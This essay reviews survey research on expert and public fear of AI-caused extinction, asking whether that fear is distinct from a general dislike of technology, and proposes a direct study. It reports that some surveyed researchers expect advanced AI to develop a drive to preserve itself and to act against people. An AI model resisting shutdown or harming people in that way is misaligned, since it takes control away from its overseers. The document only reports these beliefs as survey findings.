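For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI researchers, engineers and doctoral students to find the beliefs behind their disagreements, and 111 answered. Their views fell into two loose clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off, and they wanted human-level AI sooner. The other group wanted more caution because they saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon" over "never" when asked when anyone should build an AI better at science than the best human scientists.

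On this evidence, experts who fear AI differ from their colleagues mainly in what they think an advanced machine would do. That fits the view that their fear is specific to AI. But Field asked only about AI, so the survey could not have revealed a general dislike of technology. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field attended.

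The clusters are also less distinct than their names suggest. Of those who answered, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate these risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements.

Participants who knew the terms used in safety research tended to worry more, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. It could equally be that people who are already worried read more about safety. Field also gave each participant a short text to read, in some cases an extract from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, and found no clear change in anyone's views. Only 87 people were still taking part by then, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

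### What the American public fears and wants

In September 2026, when warnings about AI were in the headlines, Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development. At least 15 per cent of adults therefore saw at least a moderate risk but did not support a pause.

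CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey of 2,051 adults, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, so most of those who worried must have wanted it to continue in some form. The most common preference was to slow it down. People hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These answers look much more like fear of a dangerous technology than rejection of it.

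Other survey answers give more support to critics who suspect a general dislike of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and more people expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives. CBS News found that Americans on balance thought AI created more problems than it solved. The public is thus gloomier about AI in general than the researchers of 2023 were. Someone who detests AI because of their job or their electricity bill may also tell a pollster that it will destroy humanity because that is the harshest answer available.

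Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* takes the opposite view, describing fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels". That may be right, but the writer inferred it from national totals. To test it, a pollster would have to publish how the same people answered both questions.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. A lifelong dislike of technology can hardly explain such a fast rise in only one political group. But liberals may have come to dislike AI companies in the same years, and some of their new fear may reflect that.

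### How much the wording matters

None of these percentages is strong evidence on its own. A person can be "concerned" about a threat to survival without considering it a significant risk, and neither answer gives a probability. Asking for a number does not solve the problem. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI were nearly a million times lower when the experimenters first gave them the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning.

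Survey results also depend on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a median estimate of around 50 per cent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. The researchers Grace surveyed had given a median of 5 per cent in answer to nearly the same question. People who attend an event about extinction are not typical even of those who worry about AI.

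Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, because everyone sees the same wording. Even if a question leads everyone to overstate their fear, the answers can still show whether more fearful people expect fewer benefits from AI.

### Fear of AI and attitudes to science

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) is the largest study to connect people's views of AI with their views of technology in general. It uses World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. Of those who gave a view, 57 per cent said AI was good for humanity. The best predictor of that answer was whether a person thought science and technology were making the world better, and this was among the leading predictors in every country.

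People who distrust technology tend to think badly of AI, but it is less clear how much their distrust explains. Given one person who thought AI good and one who thought it bad, the study's statistical model correctly identified which was which about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Without the question on science and technology, the model was still right about 75 per cent of the time, because a person's other answers supplied much of the same information. The link also failed in some places. Of the three groups of countries the study compared, the group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco was the least optimistic about science but the most favourable to AI.

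*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. It found that people's concern about AI was associated with their general trust in science and with whether they preferred caution to unrestricted innovation.

Both studies support the critics' suspicion about dislike of AI, but neither was designed to measure fear of extinction separately. Someone who calls AI bad for humanity may be thinking of surveillance or unemployment. People can also favor caution without disliking AI.

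*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports how people rated 71 statements about what AI might do. The riskier they thought something was, the less benefit they tended to see in it, with a correlation of −0.52. Someone who welcomed AI in hospitals and dreaded it in war would fit this pattern. Because the correlation is across statements rather than people, it does not show that the people who fear AI most see the least good in it.

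### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

Critics such as Emily Bender complain that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short opening texts, or to a control group that read nothing. The headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, present problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, depending on the group. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely and how serious these would be.

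The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than extinction. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where those who read them rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was of borderline statistical significance and did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

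Hoes and Gilardi also checked which answers rose and fell together. Ratings of extinction risks formed one group and ratings of present harms another. This is some of the better evidence that the public distinguishes the two kinds of worry rather than having just one overall feeling about AI. The groups could still be related, and the experiments did not test whether either was linked to attitudes towards other technologies.

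The participants gave their ratings soon after reading a few headlines, which is very different from following years of news coverage. The result also concerns only what individuals worry about. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it does not show whether talk of extinction changes what governments regulate or what funders pay for.

### What a direct test would look like

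None of these studies directly measures how fear of extinction relates to people's views of other technologies. To measure this, researchers would need to ask a large, representative sample how likely AI is to cause human extinction, how much good they expect from it, and what they think of a range of other inventions. Somebody who fears rare disasters might be wary of AI, nuclear power and virus research without disliking technology at all, so the list should also include inventions that people resent for other reasons, such as smartphones and self-service tills, and others such as vaccines and solar panels.

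The researchers could then ask people who want to halt superintelligence what would change their minds. They would ask a randomly chosen half to suppose that nearly all specialists agreed it could be controlled, and the other half to suppose that the government had guaranteed everyone an income. People whose main worry is extinction should drop their objection more often in the first case, and people worried about work in the second. Those who would still want a halt in either case might oppose the technology itself, though some might just not believe the specialists or the government. Answers about imaginary situations are only a rough guide to what people would do in real ones.

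Such a study would probably find some correlation between fear of extinction and dislike of technology, but that would not make them the same attitude. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people dislike technology, and that 16 of those 20 fear extinction from AI, as do 40 of the other 80. The fear is then much more common among people who dislike technology, at 80 per cent against 50. But a critic who assumed that everyone with the fear disliked technology would be wrong about 40 of the 56 people who have it.
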